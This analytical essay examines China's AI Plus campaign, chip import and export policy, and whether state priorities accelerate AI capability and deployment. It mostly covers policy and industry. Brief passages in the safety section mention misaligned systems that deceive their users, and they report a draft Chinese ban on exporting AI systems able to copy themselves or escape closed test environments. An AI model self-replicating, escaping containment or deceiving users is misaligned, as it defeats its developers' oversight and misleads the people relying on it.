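# China's catch-up goals and the AI Plus initiative: do state priorities speed up AI development and deployment?

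## What it means for a state to speed up or slow down AI

AI Plus is a campaign by China's central government to use artificial intelligence in science, industry, consumption, welfare, public administration and foreign cooperation. The leadership announced it in December 2024. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, turned it into a ten-year policy, Document No. 11, with adoption targets for 2027 and 2030. The government also has two older aims. It wants to catch up with the United States in the technology itself, and it wants technological self-reliance, which means not depending on foreign suppliers for key technology, above all advanced chips.

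In *Full Stack*, a 2025 study for the American think tank RAND, Chan, Smith and colleagues judged that Chinese industrial policy "will likely accelerate" the country's progress in AI. But the state also requires developers to register and test their public chatbots, has told the largest Chinese AI firms not to buy Nvidia's chips, and in October 2026 proposed limits on exporting the country's most advanced models. Whether it speeds up AI on balance is an empirical question that is hard to answer, because nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the state.

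### Who acts for the state

In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Matt Sheehan maps the bodies involved and warns that outsiders can see little of their internal politics. The Communist Party holds the real power. Its leaders, headed by Xi Jinping, set the direction, and Party committees sit inside the state agencies that carry it out. The State Council issues the major development plans, such as the national AI plan of 2017 and Document No. 11.

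The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy, has strong influence over funding, and coordinates AI Plus. Sheehan reports that after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the leadership apparently asked it to coordinate AI policy across the ministries as well, though nobody announced this and he cannot tell how well the coordination works. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees AI in industry, and its subordinate institutes write standards and run tests. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the regulator, has led the writing and enforcement of the binding AI rules. It also runs the filing system, under which public-facing generative AI services must register and pass a security assessment.

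Provinces and cities subsidise AI companies, buy their products and offer sites for trials. Officials can mobilise state-owned firms more easily than other companies. These firms remain the preferred instruments in upstream and security-sensitive sectors, according to *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026). Private developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI build many of the best-known models. The state steers private firms by regulating them, holding minority stakes, maintaining a Party presence inside them and designating some as champions.

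The state bodies involved have different priorities. The NDRC is responsible for growth, the CAC is mainly responsible for controlling content, and mayors need projects they can present as achievements. It is therefore more useful to examine the effects of a particular action by a particular body than those of "the state" as a whole.

### Accelerators, brakes and the missing comparison

A state action is an accelerator if AI capability or deployment advances faster with it than it would have without it. It is a brake if, by the same comparison, it delays, narrows or stops development or deployment. Most of the difficulty is in establishing the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the action.

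Suppose the share of factories using AI in a province rises from 20 to 50 percent in the two years after the province introduces a subsidy. The subsidy accounts for all 30 points if the share would otherwise have stayed at 20 percent, but for only 5 if cheaper models and competition would have raised it to 45 percent anyway. The province would report the same increase in either case, so even an accurate adoption figure cannot show how much adoption a policy caused. This limitation applies to the NDRC's statement, reported in Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) on 1 December, that AI penetration in key industries had passed 80 percent.

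Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, concedes that nobody can fully separate the effect of such a policy from existing momentum, and that officials sometimes claim credit for what was already happening. He still believes that two earlier campaigns, Internet Plus in 2015 and the AI plan of 2017, made a material difference, because he followed both closely and talked to entrepreneurs, investors and students at the time. His testimony is informed, but measuring the effect would require a comparison, such as between similar cities that joined a campaign at different dates. Even that comparison could mislead, because rich cities with many technology firms tend to act first and would probably have adopted the technology first anyway.

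Whether a state speeds up or slows down AI also depends on what its policy is compared with. In April 2023 the CAC published draft rules for generative AI that would have required all training data and outputs to be true and accurate, a standard no developer could meet. Scholars and companies objected, and the final rules of July 2023 were much milder though still burdensome, according to a history of Chinese AI policy from the Carnegie Endowment. The final rules sped up development compared with the draft, but probably slowed it compared with having no rules at all. People who disagree about whether Beijing helped or hindered its developers that year may agree on the facts and simply be using different baselines.

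Some acceleration is also temporary. If a hospital installs a diagnostic model in 2026 to please the provincial government, but would otherwise have bought one in 2028, the government's influence puts it ahead only for those two years.

### Three speeds

AI can speed up in some respects and slow down in others. Frontier capability is what the most capable models can do at a given time. Breadth of deployment is how widely firms, public bodies and households use existing systems. A third measure is the time developers spend testing a model before release, where "faster" means a shorter interval. Outsiders can measure capability by running benchmarks on openly released models, and there are official statistics on adoption, whatever their quality. There is very little public evidence from China on testing time. In July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*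 (Chen, 2026) reported that Chinese authorities had started to build a state-led safety benchmark for large models, but a benchmark determines what testers measure, not how long they spend testing.

A single policy can raise one of these speeds and lower another. For example, according to the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, the Chinese government directed firms including ByteDance and Alibaba not to buy Nvidia chips, citing security concerns, while Huawei and others expanded their own chip production. Such an order gives domestic chipmakers customers, which may help Chinese AI in the 2030s. In the meantime, a laboratory that trains on weaker or fewer chips will probably produce a weaker model than it could have.

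The export curbs proposed in October 2026 could slow frontier development while hardly affecting deployment at home. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a draft that would restrict exports of the core technology of certain very large models, including some with two trillion parameters or more (parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets). The newspaper judged the curbs likely to hamper development, because laboratories are training ever larger models. A factory in Shandong could keep using the same models, since the draft concerns exports. The draft would also exempt open-source technology already in the public domain and offer streamlined licences for other open-source exports. Part of it is already binding. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that exporters of the listed technologies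 have had to register since the day the Ministry of Commerce published the draft.

State limits on building data centres can also help frontier AI development. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes local governments that raced to build data centres to meet digital targets, often with little regard for demand. Under the plan, the central government now coordinates where computing capacity is located. This slows down cities that want their own data centres. But scattered small centres compete for the same limited supply of AI chips, and developers may get more useful computing power if those chips go to large, well-run clusters instead.

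Regulation can also speed up AI deployment by permitting uses that would otherwise be illegal. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, points out in the same forum that a driverless car cannot legally use a public road until somebody changes the law. Chinese regulators set up trial zones, authorised pilot programmes and gradually wrote rules on liability and insurance. Robotaxis have since reached more than 20 Chinese cities, compared with six in the United States where commercial service is allowed. The two countries differ in too many other ways for that gap to measure the effect of the rules.

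### The accelerator claim in five premises

Chinese leaders seem to believe that central campaigns work. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes AI Plus as resting on what they regard as a proven recipe, which begins with a clear signal of demand from the central government. Spelled out, the claim that this recipe accelerates AI has five premises:

1. China's leaders rank catching up in AI very high among their goals.
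2. The goal reaches officials lower down as rewards for acting on it.
3. Those rewards change what AI developers do.
4. Capability or deployment then advances faster than it would have otherwise.
5. Safety controls do not cancel the effect.

The argument needs all of its premises to be true. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument only about a one-in-three chance. If any premise is false, this explanation is wrong, but the state might still speed up AI by another route, such as paying for computing power directly.

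How often leaders mention AI is weak evidence of how high they rank it. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute writes in the DigiChina forum that the new Five-Year Plan mentions AI 52 times, against six in the previous one, but this shows only that leaders are paying attention to it. Their choices when AI development conflicts with other goals are better evidence. In 2023 the leadership gave up some control over content to help developers who had fallen behind, which supports the premise that AI is a high priority. But in the crackdown of 2020 to 2022, it accepted heavy damage to technology companies for the sake of control. According to the Carnegie Endowment account, it believed at the time that China had largely caught up. So the priority may last only as long as leaders think China is behind. It may also be more about using AI than making it more capable. Johanna Costigan notes in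 the same forum that the plan encourages exploring paths to "general-purpose AI", but that the government's work programme for 2026 does not mention artificial general intelligence.

The evidence that officials gain from promoting AI comes mostly from close observers. Sheehan writes that officials who act on a central signal can expect better performance ratings and faster promotion, and MacroPolo, a research outlet on the Chinese economy, described the 2017 plan in much the same way. Promotion records would be stronger evidence if they showed that officials with AI projects rose faster than comparable colleagues without them. Even local officials who want these rewards may lack the money to promote AI. Sheehan cites a fall in government revenue from about 25 percent of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19 percent or so in 2025.

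Whether rewards change what developers do is hard to judge, because a company can serve a state goal for its own reasons. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management gives examples of both kinds in the DigiChina forum. Zhipu, a Beijing developer, adapted its models to Huawei and Cambricon chips because large public contracts in effect require it, so the state seems to have influenced that choice. DeepSeek gave away its model weights, the trained numbers that make a model work, which also suits official policy. But Sun reads this as a sensible commercial bet for a company short of computing power, and if he is right, DeepSeek might well have done the same under an indifferent government. Evidence that rewards change what developers do has to come from cases like Zhipu's, where the firm would have had little reason to act as it did without the incentive. Sheehan's remark that the best Chinese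 start-ups have traditionally avoided government entanglements is evidence against such an effect.

The best evidence that state priorities speed up AI deployment would be a jump in adoption where a policy applied and no jump in similar places where it did not. For frontier development, the best evidence would be a model that a laboratory could not have trained without state help. Shallow adoption would count against the claim that state priorities speed up AI, and Hope (2025), in *'AI +' Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation*, reports that experts found existing efforts superficial. Obstacles that a campaign cannot remove would also count against it. In China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026), Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's own think tank, says manufacturers are held back mainly by strict data and reliability requirements, varied production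 settings and cost, not by the limits of the models. Subsidies can lower the cost, but setting a target does not by itself remove any of these obstacles.

Adoption figures also depend on definitions. Shortly after the NDRC gave its figure of over 80 percent, an MIIT official put AI adoption among larger manufacturers at just over 30 percent, according to Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). Both may be right, since they cover different groups and perhaps use different definitions of AI use. Showing acceleration requires using the same measure throughout.

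The last premise concerns the balance between the state's promotion of AI and its restraints on it. Document No. 11, which the State Council (2025) addressed to every province and ministry, sets percentage targets and deadlines for adoption but none for safety. It also orders better arrangements for tolerating trial and error in AI applications. Both details support the premise, but they are evidence of intentions rather than conduct. Policy texts often leave even the intentions unclear. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued joint opinions on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using software, and Trivium China summed up the approach as speeding up development and strengthening security at the same time. The effect of such a policy depends on which of the two aims officials act on.

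Most of the evidence against the idea that state priorities speed up AI concerns the few developers that build the strongest models. The Carnegie Endowment cites reports that authorities in Zhejiang province screened DeepSeek's prospective investors and told recruiters to leave its staff alone, and that some employees surrendered their passports. Such controls affect these developers, while the adoption drive reaches millions of potential users. The controls could therefore cancel a gain in capability without reducing a gain in deployment.

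### Why the speeds could matter for safety

Faster deployment could make AI more dangerous, though it does not do so by itself. An AI system that makes or shapes decisions in more places has more chances to fail, and if many organisations rely on the same few models, one fault can appear in all of them at once. An institution working to a deadline may install a system before its staff understand how it fails. The United States Studies Centre observes that the tight 2027 target gives institutions a reason to act quickly, and Zhu Keli, an economist whom Xinhua interviewed, warned against a rush in education, healthcare and public governance. But wide use in low-stakes settings also reveals faults early, while they are still easy to correct.

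Shorter testing matters most for misaligned behaviour, in which a system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Such behaviour may appear only in unusual situations, and testers with less time will try fewer of them. But the value of a longer test depends on what it covers. Sheehan notes that the CAC focused on political risks for most of the past five years, and began paying more attention to cyberattacks, psychological harm and AI agents only in the last two or so. An extra month spent checking a chatbot's answers about Taiwan would delay its release and reveal almost nothing about whether it deceives its users.

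Chinese officials treat some of these dangers as real. The October draft would ban the export of AI systems with high success rates at copying themselves or escaping developers' closed test environments, according to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. The ban shows concern about what a model might do, but it isn't evidence that Chinese deployment has caused such an event.

The effect can even reverse, depending on how reliable the system is. The NDRC wants to prioritize uses that include mining, work at height and emergency response. An unreliable system could kill people in any of these jobs, while a reliable one could take workers out of the places where they now get killed.

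## Catching up and self-reliance as state goals

China's leaders want to catch up with the United States in AI, become self-reliant, and lead the world. A country can lead in AI without being self-reliant. American developers, for example, have the leading models but rely on chips made in Taiwan. China would likewise become more dependent if its laboratories closed the gap with imported chips. Training every model on Chinese chips would make the country self-reliant, even if its models were two years behind the American ones.

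These goals can conflict for a developer. A laboratory that only wants to catch up should buy the best chips it can get, wherever they come from. To make China self-reliant, it should buy Huawei's chips and help the company's engineers find faults in them, even though this may delay its own models.

### The goals in the official texts

The State Council set out all of these aims in July 2017, in the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. In the English version, DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), it concedes a gap with developed countries and lists what China lacks, including major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It then sets milestones for three dates:

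| Year | Intended position in the world | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced levels | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading overall, and the main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

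China's milestones were to catch up by 2020 and lead by 2030, and none of them includes a target for the share of chips that come from Chinese suppliers. The industry targets have been easier to check and to meet than the technological ones. Global Times put the core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2026, which is above the target for 2030. But that is an official figure, officials may count more companies than they did in 2017, and an industry can grow large by selling applications while its best models remain behind.

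MIIT followed in December 2017 with a three-year action plan that contained more concrete metrics, as DigiChina's *Translation* of it explains. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) wrote in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that the large technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. Because companies were trying to catch up before the state made it a national goal, the plan does not explain all of the progress after 2017.

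On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership group, held its first study session on AI since 2018. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the state media summary as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Xi expressed the catch-up goal when he told his colleagues to face up to the disparities and redouble their efforts. For self-reliance, he called for China to master high-end chips and basic software and build an "autonomously controllable" system for AI. He also spoke of winning superiority in the field.

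Translators differ on how ambitious that last phrase is. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) translates it as winning "the advantage", which could mean a strong position rather than first place. The words on chips were less ambiguous. Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, read them at the time as more bad news for Nvidia in China, and later that year Beijing stopped its biggest technology companies from buying one of Nvidia's products for the Chinese market.

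The technology part of China's 15th Five-Year Plan has self-reliance in its title. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, chips and AI appear in different sections. Integrated circuits and basic software are among the technologies for which the state will adopt "unconventional measures" to force breakthroughs. AI is in the next section, on frontier research, with quantum technology and biotechnology. The AI tasks include better AI chips, research on how models are built, and interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its outputs. The plan uses its most urgent language for the inputs to AI and sets out a more ordinary research programme for the models themselves.

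American policy probably explains some of this urgency. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute notes in the DigiChina forum that Chinese planners drafted the previous Five-Year Plan before Washington imposed broad controls on chip exports, and treated semiconductors as one development priority among several. The new plan focuses much more on removing bottlenecks and controlling critical technologies. Still, Arcesati warns in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that embracing AI so completely does not ensure success.

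### Money and political attention

The state was investing in technology start-ups long before it took an interest in AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese governments created an average of 238 venture capital funds a year between 2013 and 2018, and the 2017 plan redirected this system of funds towards AI. Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity investment in AI companies rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017. This jump is weak evidence of the plan's effect, because the State Council only published the plan in July 2017, and private and foreign investors supplied a substantial part of the money.

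In January 2025 the state added a National AI Industry Investment Fund of about 60 billion yuan, or roughly $8 billion. This is a small sum for the largest developers. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million units of one Nvidia graphics card, at a combined list price of over $35 billion, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The constraint on these companies is getting permission to buy better chips, which an investment fund cannot provide. A young laboratory that cannot raise billions itself has more to gain from public money.

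Bank lending may matter more than the fund. Triolo writes in the DigiChina forum that loans to small and medium-sized technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, and that some large banks aimed to increase lending to innovative companies by around 30 percent. These loans go to all kinds of technology firms, though, and nobody has shown how much of the money reaches AI laboratories.

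The state has also become a part-owner of DeepSeek, according to Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a collection of observations from July's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. They write that the company has no conventional business model, and that its valuation rests on its status as a national champion and on expected state support. A laboratory in that position can spend more time on research and less on finding customers, which could speed up its model development. Other start-ups have turned down state investment. Firms that plan to expand abroad often resist offers from central and local government, because foreign customers and regulators may distrust a company that the Chinese state partly owns.

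Political attention also brings companies both help and pressure. The Carnegie Endowment reports that after DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, the leadership invited prominent AI developers to high-level Party meetings. A company with that kind of access can expect help from lower-level officials, but it also finds it harder to refuse their requests, even those with no legal force. DeepSeek's staff have experienced both the help and the pressure, and some reportedly had to surrender their passports.

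### Domestic chips and foreign software

Most of the pressure to use Chinese chips works through prices. Charles Sun of Yale writes in the DigiChina forum that the Ministry of Finance has proposed that public bodies count domestic products as 20 percent cheaper when they compare bids. If a Chinese server costs 1.2 million yuan and a foreign one 1 million, the buyer would count the Chinese bid as 960,000 yuan and choose it. A Chinese supplier could charge up to 25 percent more than a foreign competitor before losing its advantage.

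Some local governments also subsidise electricity, and Sun cites reports that this has cut power costs by up to half for some data centres that install Chinese AI chips. At half the price, a data centre can run chips that need twice as much electricity for the same work without paying more. The public pays for the extra power, so companies have less reason to avoid inefficient chips.

Other measures are compulsory. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) repeats 2025 reports that Beijing had barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres. Such a ban does not directly stop a private laboratory from renting Nvidia chips in a private data centre. But the Five-Year Plan also calls for the government to buy computing services, and a developer that wants to use state-funded computing power, or to sell models that run on it, must make its models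 work on Chinese hardware. Zhipu had already adapted its models for this reason.

State-owned firms face stricter limits. Bloomberg reported in January 2026, according to an account reposted on SoylentNews, that Beijing would let companies buy Nvidia's H200 chip for commercial use but, citing security, would exclude state-owned enterprises, critical infrastructure, the military and sensitive government agencies.

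There is less evidence that Beijing has ordered state firms to drop foreign AI software. *China and the US now warn against each other's AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes the best-documented case of official pressure, an alert from July 2026. MIIT claimed that certain versions of Claude Code, a programming tool from the American developer Anthropic, contained a back door that could send users' data to a remote server without their consent. It told users to uninstall those versions or upgrade. The alert did not single out state firms, and it was not a ban, since users could keep the tool by upgrading.

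Alibaba, a private company, went further and told its staff to stop using Anthropic's tools from 10 July. Anthropic had accused Alibaba the month before of trying to copy Anthropic's models. Either this dispute or official suspicion could explain Alibaba's decision, so it is poor evidence of what the state can make a company do.

When firms do replace foreign tools, Chinese AI companies gain customers, but the firms themselves may lose productivity. If the best programming assistant is American, engineers who have to use a Chinese one instead will work more slowly until it catches up. Claude Code is not officially sold in China, yet programmers there use it widely, which suggests that many of them consider it better than the domestic alternatives.

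### When self-reliance delays a model

Catching up and self-reliance conflict most in training, where a laboratory runs thousands of chips for weeks or months to produce a new model. As a hypothetical example, suppose a training run takes 90 days on a cluster of Nvidia chips, and a cluster with the same number of Chinese chips has 60 percent of the effective throughput, which is the useful work done per day after accounting for breakdowns and idle time. The same run would take 90 / 0.6 = 150 days on the Chinese chips.

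The laboratory could get back to 90 days with about 67 percent more chips if throughput grew in proportion, which is hard to achieve in large clusters. Its engineers must also adapt their software. If that takes 30 days and the laboratory adds no chips, the model arrives after 180 days instead of 90. The delay is the same if the engineers spend 30 days adapting the software, the run fails after 60 more, and they start again on Nvidia chips.

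DeepSeek may have had a similar failure. According to press reports from 2025, officials encouraged the company to train on Huawei's chips after the success of R1, and the attempt delayed its next model. James repeats the claim that DeepSeek tried and failed to train R2, the planned successor, on Huawei hardware.

That retelling adds no new evidence, and it is unclear from the reports how much of the delay official encouragement caused. DeepSeek might well have tested Huawei's chips without any prompting, because it could not count on Nvidia. In April 2025 Washington banned the sale even of chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier American rules, and it did not promise to license one of them, the H20, until July. But the story is technically plausible, because Chinese developers still had trouble training on domestic chips a year later. If the story is accurate, officials can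 change what a leading developer does, and in this case the change slowed the developer down.

Official pressure on companies to use a particular chip also conflicts with the state's own principles, because it limits their choice of technology. In the 2017 plan, the State Council promised to respect such choices. The new Five-Year Plan would give leading companies more freedom to choose their technical methods in national research projects.

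### Domestic training in 2026

The position had improved by mid-2026, but Chinese chips had not replaced Nvidia's for the most demanding work. People in the industry told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the leading international chips. Chinese developers of frontier models still relied largely on chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, which they used through partners outside mainland China. Moonshot AI allegedly had access to such chips in Southeast Asia.

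Zhipu is the main counterexample, since it has trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. This shows that a Chinese laboratory can train a serious model on domestic hardware, but not how much longer the work took or how much more it cost. The developers with reliable access to Nvidia chips have not done the same.

Huawei is trying to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. At the Shanghai conference it displayed the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links up to 8,192 chips so they can work almost like a single computer. Triolo expects state-backed cloud providers, telecom operators and state-owned firms to be its first users. Independent laboratories would probably start with smaller jobs, such as fine-tuning existing models, and move their largest training runs to it only after it had proved reliable. Huawei had scheduled the full version for the last quarter of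 2026, so any effect on frontier models is unlikely to show before 2027.

The policy could still help China catch up in the long run, since it gives domestic chipmakers customers to learn from. Domestic chips would also protect China if Washington, which has changed its rules several times, cut off supplies again. Graylin and colleagues cite projections made in the US Congress that China will produce its own equivalent of the H200 in 2028. That would be an achievement for self-reliance, but Nvidia was already selling a more advanced generation of chips in 2026.

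### Which government is holding back the chips?

The US and Chinese governments both restrict the supply of Nvidia chips, so either could cause a shortage at a Chinese laboratory. The H200 makes it possible to distinguish the two causes, because the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell it to approved Chinese customers since December 2025. The H200 is one generation behind Blackwell but has about six times the performance of the H20, which Huawei's products could only just rival at the start of 2026.

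Chinese customs officials nevertheless told agents in January 2026 that Nvidia's H200 chip could not enter the country. Later that month Beijing approved the import of several hundred thousand, mainly for three internet companies, according to The Straits Times' *China gives green light to importing first batch of Nvidia's H200* (2026). It was also considering whether to require buyers to take a quota of domestic chips as a condition. The approval had little immediate effect. By May the United States had cleared ten Chinese firms to buy the chip, but they held back after receiving guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026). In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible.

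The first deliveries arrived by August, and the NDRC approved each purchase. By early November, China's own policy restricted H200 imports more tightly than American policy did. About 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong, AsiaOne reported, because Beijing had still not authorised large imports. Several major internet companies had received about 10,000 each, which was 10 to 13 percent of the American limit, reported as 75,000 to 100,000 chips per customer.

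US export controls still block sales of Blackwell chips to Chinese buyers. In late October, sellers on mainland China's unofficial market were asking more than 20 million yuan for a single Blackwell server. The US controls slow down Chinese developers that train on H200s because they cannot get Blackwells, but the Chinese government is responsible for the delay when developers train on Huawei chips because they cannot import H200s.

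The two policies also affect each other. Engadget reports that Beijing's guidance in the spring responded to unspecified changes on the American side. Chinese officials worry that the H200s contain hidden vulnerabilities, because the chips must pass through the United States so that its government can collect a 25 percent share of each sale. Beijing might therefore restrict imports less if Washington had never restricted exports. But it might have protected Huawei anyway, since the State Council named high-end chips as a weakness in 2017, five years before the main American controls.

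Import figures alone exaggerate the harm to Chinese developers. James reports that most of each company's allowance of American chips must stay outside the mainland, where the company can presumably still use them. Beijing's policy may thus move training abroad more than it prevents it. This is an odd result for a policy aimed at self-reliance, because a laboratory that trains in a foreign data centre depends on a foreign government as well as on foreign chips.

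Officials seem to have looked for a compromise. In July 2026 they reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should prioritize Chinese chips for inference, or running a finished model for its users. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 H200s. This policy protects the training of frontier models but puts deployment at a disadvantage. Graylin and colleagues judge that linking many weaker chips is a workable but expensive way to train a model, and much less effective at lowering the cost of running one. Companies that follow the official preference may have to charge more for everyday AI services, just as the government is trying to spread those services through the economy under the AI Plus initiative.

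### Did scarcity make developers more efficient?

Some observers think the chip shortage has helped Chinese AI by forcing developers to do more with less, and there is some evidence for this. Graylin and colleagues found that laboratories had reorganised their work around the shortage, and that adaptations such as more efficient algorithms may last even if chip restrictions change. The government has responded to the shortage too. Kendra Schaefer writes in the DigiChina forum that planners now want to move companies and public bodies onto large shared cloud services, because isolated data centres leave chips idle. She cites a cloud utilisation rate of about 28 percent in China, compared with roughly 60 percent in the United States.

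Efficiency can cancel the delay in the illustrative training run. If engineers find a method that needs 40 percent less computation, the run on the slower chips takes 90 days instead of 150, which matches the Nvidia cluster's time without the method. But with the same method, the Nvidia cluster would finish in 54 days. Scarcity helps the laboratory only if the method saves more time than the weaker chips add, and if engineers with plenty of chips would have found it much later or not at all.

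DeepSeek's early success does not settle the question, because the company released its V3 model in late 2024 and R1 a few weeks later, before Beijing's import restrictions of 2025. If a shortage drove DeepSeek to build those models so cheaply, American export controls were the likelier cause, and Chinese policy deserves little of the credit. How much the American controls contributed is also uncertain. The Carnegie Endowment concludes that the 2022 controls had only a modest effect, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules.

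Efficiency does not appear to have replaced the missing chips, judging by what developers are willing to pay for them. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier, according to a source in a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. Buyers paid this although the H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip, and while hundreds of thousands of H200s sat in Hong Kong. Some of the demand may come from companies that want to run models rather than train them.

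## How the AI Plus initiative turns a national target into pressure

The State Council completed Document No. 11 on 21 August 2025 and published it five days later. According to Sheehan, the NDRC, which coordinates the campaign, also wrote the text. The document has no budget and assigns no tasks to other ministries. Its only numerical targets are for adoption, which is to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Ministries, local officials and companies have to work out for themselves how to respond.

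### Fields, goals and support

The State Council wants AI to spread through six fields. Science and technology comes first on the list, which Sheehan takes as a sign that the leaders expect the most from AI there. Industry includes factories, farms, and services such as law and finance. For consumption, the government wants more AI phones, connected cars, household robots and companionship apps. People's livelihoods covers work, schools, healthcare and care for the elderly. Governance includes city services, policing and pollution monitoring. Global cooperation includes sharing open-source models and helping poorer countries build their own AI capacity.

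The State Council asks for different paces in different areas. It wants to accelerate the use of AI in farming and public tendering, but it wants hospitals to introduce AI-assisted diagnosis "in an orderly fashion" and government offices to proceed in a "safe, steady, and orderly" way. Nobody has defined what counts as orderly, but a cautious health official could cite the word to justify a delay.

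Concern about job losses could also give officials a reason to go slowly. The State Council asks for stronger assessment of AI's employment risks, and Sheehan had not seen a higher-ranking document address unemployment from AI directly. He links this to protests by Wuhan drivers against robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu, and to rumours that the NDRC had ordered a major study of the problem.

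The 2027 and 2030 adoption targets cover "new generation" smart devices and AI agents. The government also wants the "intelligent economy" to be a major source of growth by 2030. Its goal for 2035 is for China to have fully entered a new stage of intelligent economy and society, but it set no numerical target for this.

Most of the remaining items concern what developers and users need, such as computing power, data and trained people. Three of the measures could change how officials calculate their own risks:

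- **Procurement.** The State Council wants to make full use of government purchasing. A young company that sells to a city government gets revenue and a customer it can show to others.
- **Patient capital.** This is money from investors who will wait years for a return. The State Council also wants arrangements for sharing losses and selling stakes, and better ways to evaluate investments of state money in AI. The manager of a state fund has more reason to back a risky start-up if a loss does not automatically count as a mistake.
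- **Tolerance for failed trials.** Officials who test AI should face less risk of punishment when a trial does not work.

Sheehan calls the last of these part of "policy as permission". The document gives ambitious officials political cover to experiment, which costs the central government almost nothing. He thinks it could also influence the courts, because the State Council wants copyright rules suited to AI development and judges may take this as a reason to let developers train models on copyrighted works. That would help developers of the most capable models as well as users of existing ones.

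### Numbers for adoption, none for safety

Item 14 of the document is about safety. The State Council wants to prevent risks from opaque models, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and biased algorithms. It calls for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies, and for rules that differ by type and level of risk. The item contains no number or date, and no agency is responsible for carrying it out.

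Safety is harder to measure than adoption, but some parts are easy to count. The State Council could have required a certain share of AI agents to pass an independent test before use, or set a maximum number of hours for reporting a serious failure.

The omission may be defensible because safety rules are usually conditions rather than targets. Every public chatbot in China has to go through the filing system, so the government does not need a target for the percentage that do. But a steel company that builds an agent to adjust its own furnaces would not normally have to file it, and the campaign promotes this kind of industrial use. For these uses, officials have a national adoption target but no comparable national safety requirement in the same document.

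### What does 70 percent measure?

The State Council did not explain how to calculate the penetration rate. The Chinese original, 国务院 (2025), uses the same word for both years, 普及率, which means roughly how common something has become. Georgetown's CSET translates it as "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030, so an English reader could wrongly suspect that the measure changed. The Chinese sentence also has a word meaning "and so on" after the devices and agents, so other applications may count too.

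The text does not specify whether the 70 percent refers to people, companies or devices. Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy*, a commentary published on the night of the announcement, took it to mean that over 70 percent of people in China would use AI daily. Sheehan asked several people, some of them Chinese specialists in law or policy, whether the target covered the six fields or the whole economy. They gave different answers, and most added that the text was unclear.

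A city's reported AI adoption rate depends heavily on how it defines adoption. Suppose a city has 1,000 firms, of which 720 own at least one laptop with built-in AI functions and 90 use an AI agent in production. The city can report 72 percent adoption if it counts firms with these laptops, which meets the 2027 target, or 9 percent if it counts firms with agents. If it counts firms with either, the rate is between 72 and 81 percent, depending on how many firms have both.

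The definition also determines the cheapest way to improve. Going from 72 to 90 percent on the device measure requires another 180 firms to buy a laptop, which costs about 1.1 million yuan at 6,000 yuan each. Going from 9 to 70 percent on the agent measure requires another 610 firms to change how they produce things, which costs 305 million yuan if each project costs 500,000. A mayor who can choose the measure will probably prefer the laptops, many of which the firms would have bought anyway to replace old ones.

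An MIIT official said in late 2026 that shipments of smart devices, including AI phones and computers, had exceeded 100 million in the first half of the year, according to Global Times. This figure doesn't measure how much people use the AI functions on those devices.

Sheehan considers the targets wildly optimistic and close to impossible. That is fair if they refer to agents that do real work across the economy, but the targets could be easy to meet on the device measure.

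### Call and response

Sheehan uses the term "call-and-response" policy to explain how a vague document can still have large effects. The leadership makes the call by publishing a plan with grand goals and hundreds of things to promote. Officials mainly learn from such a plan that the technology has become a priority and that they will benefit from doing something about it, almost regardless of what they choose. An American law, by contrast, would normally specify who must do what, with which powers and how much money.

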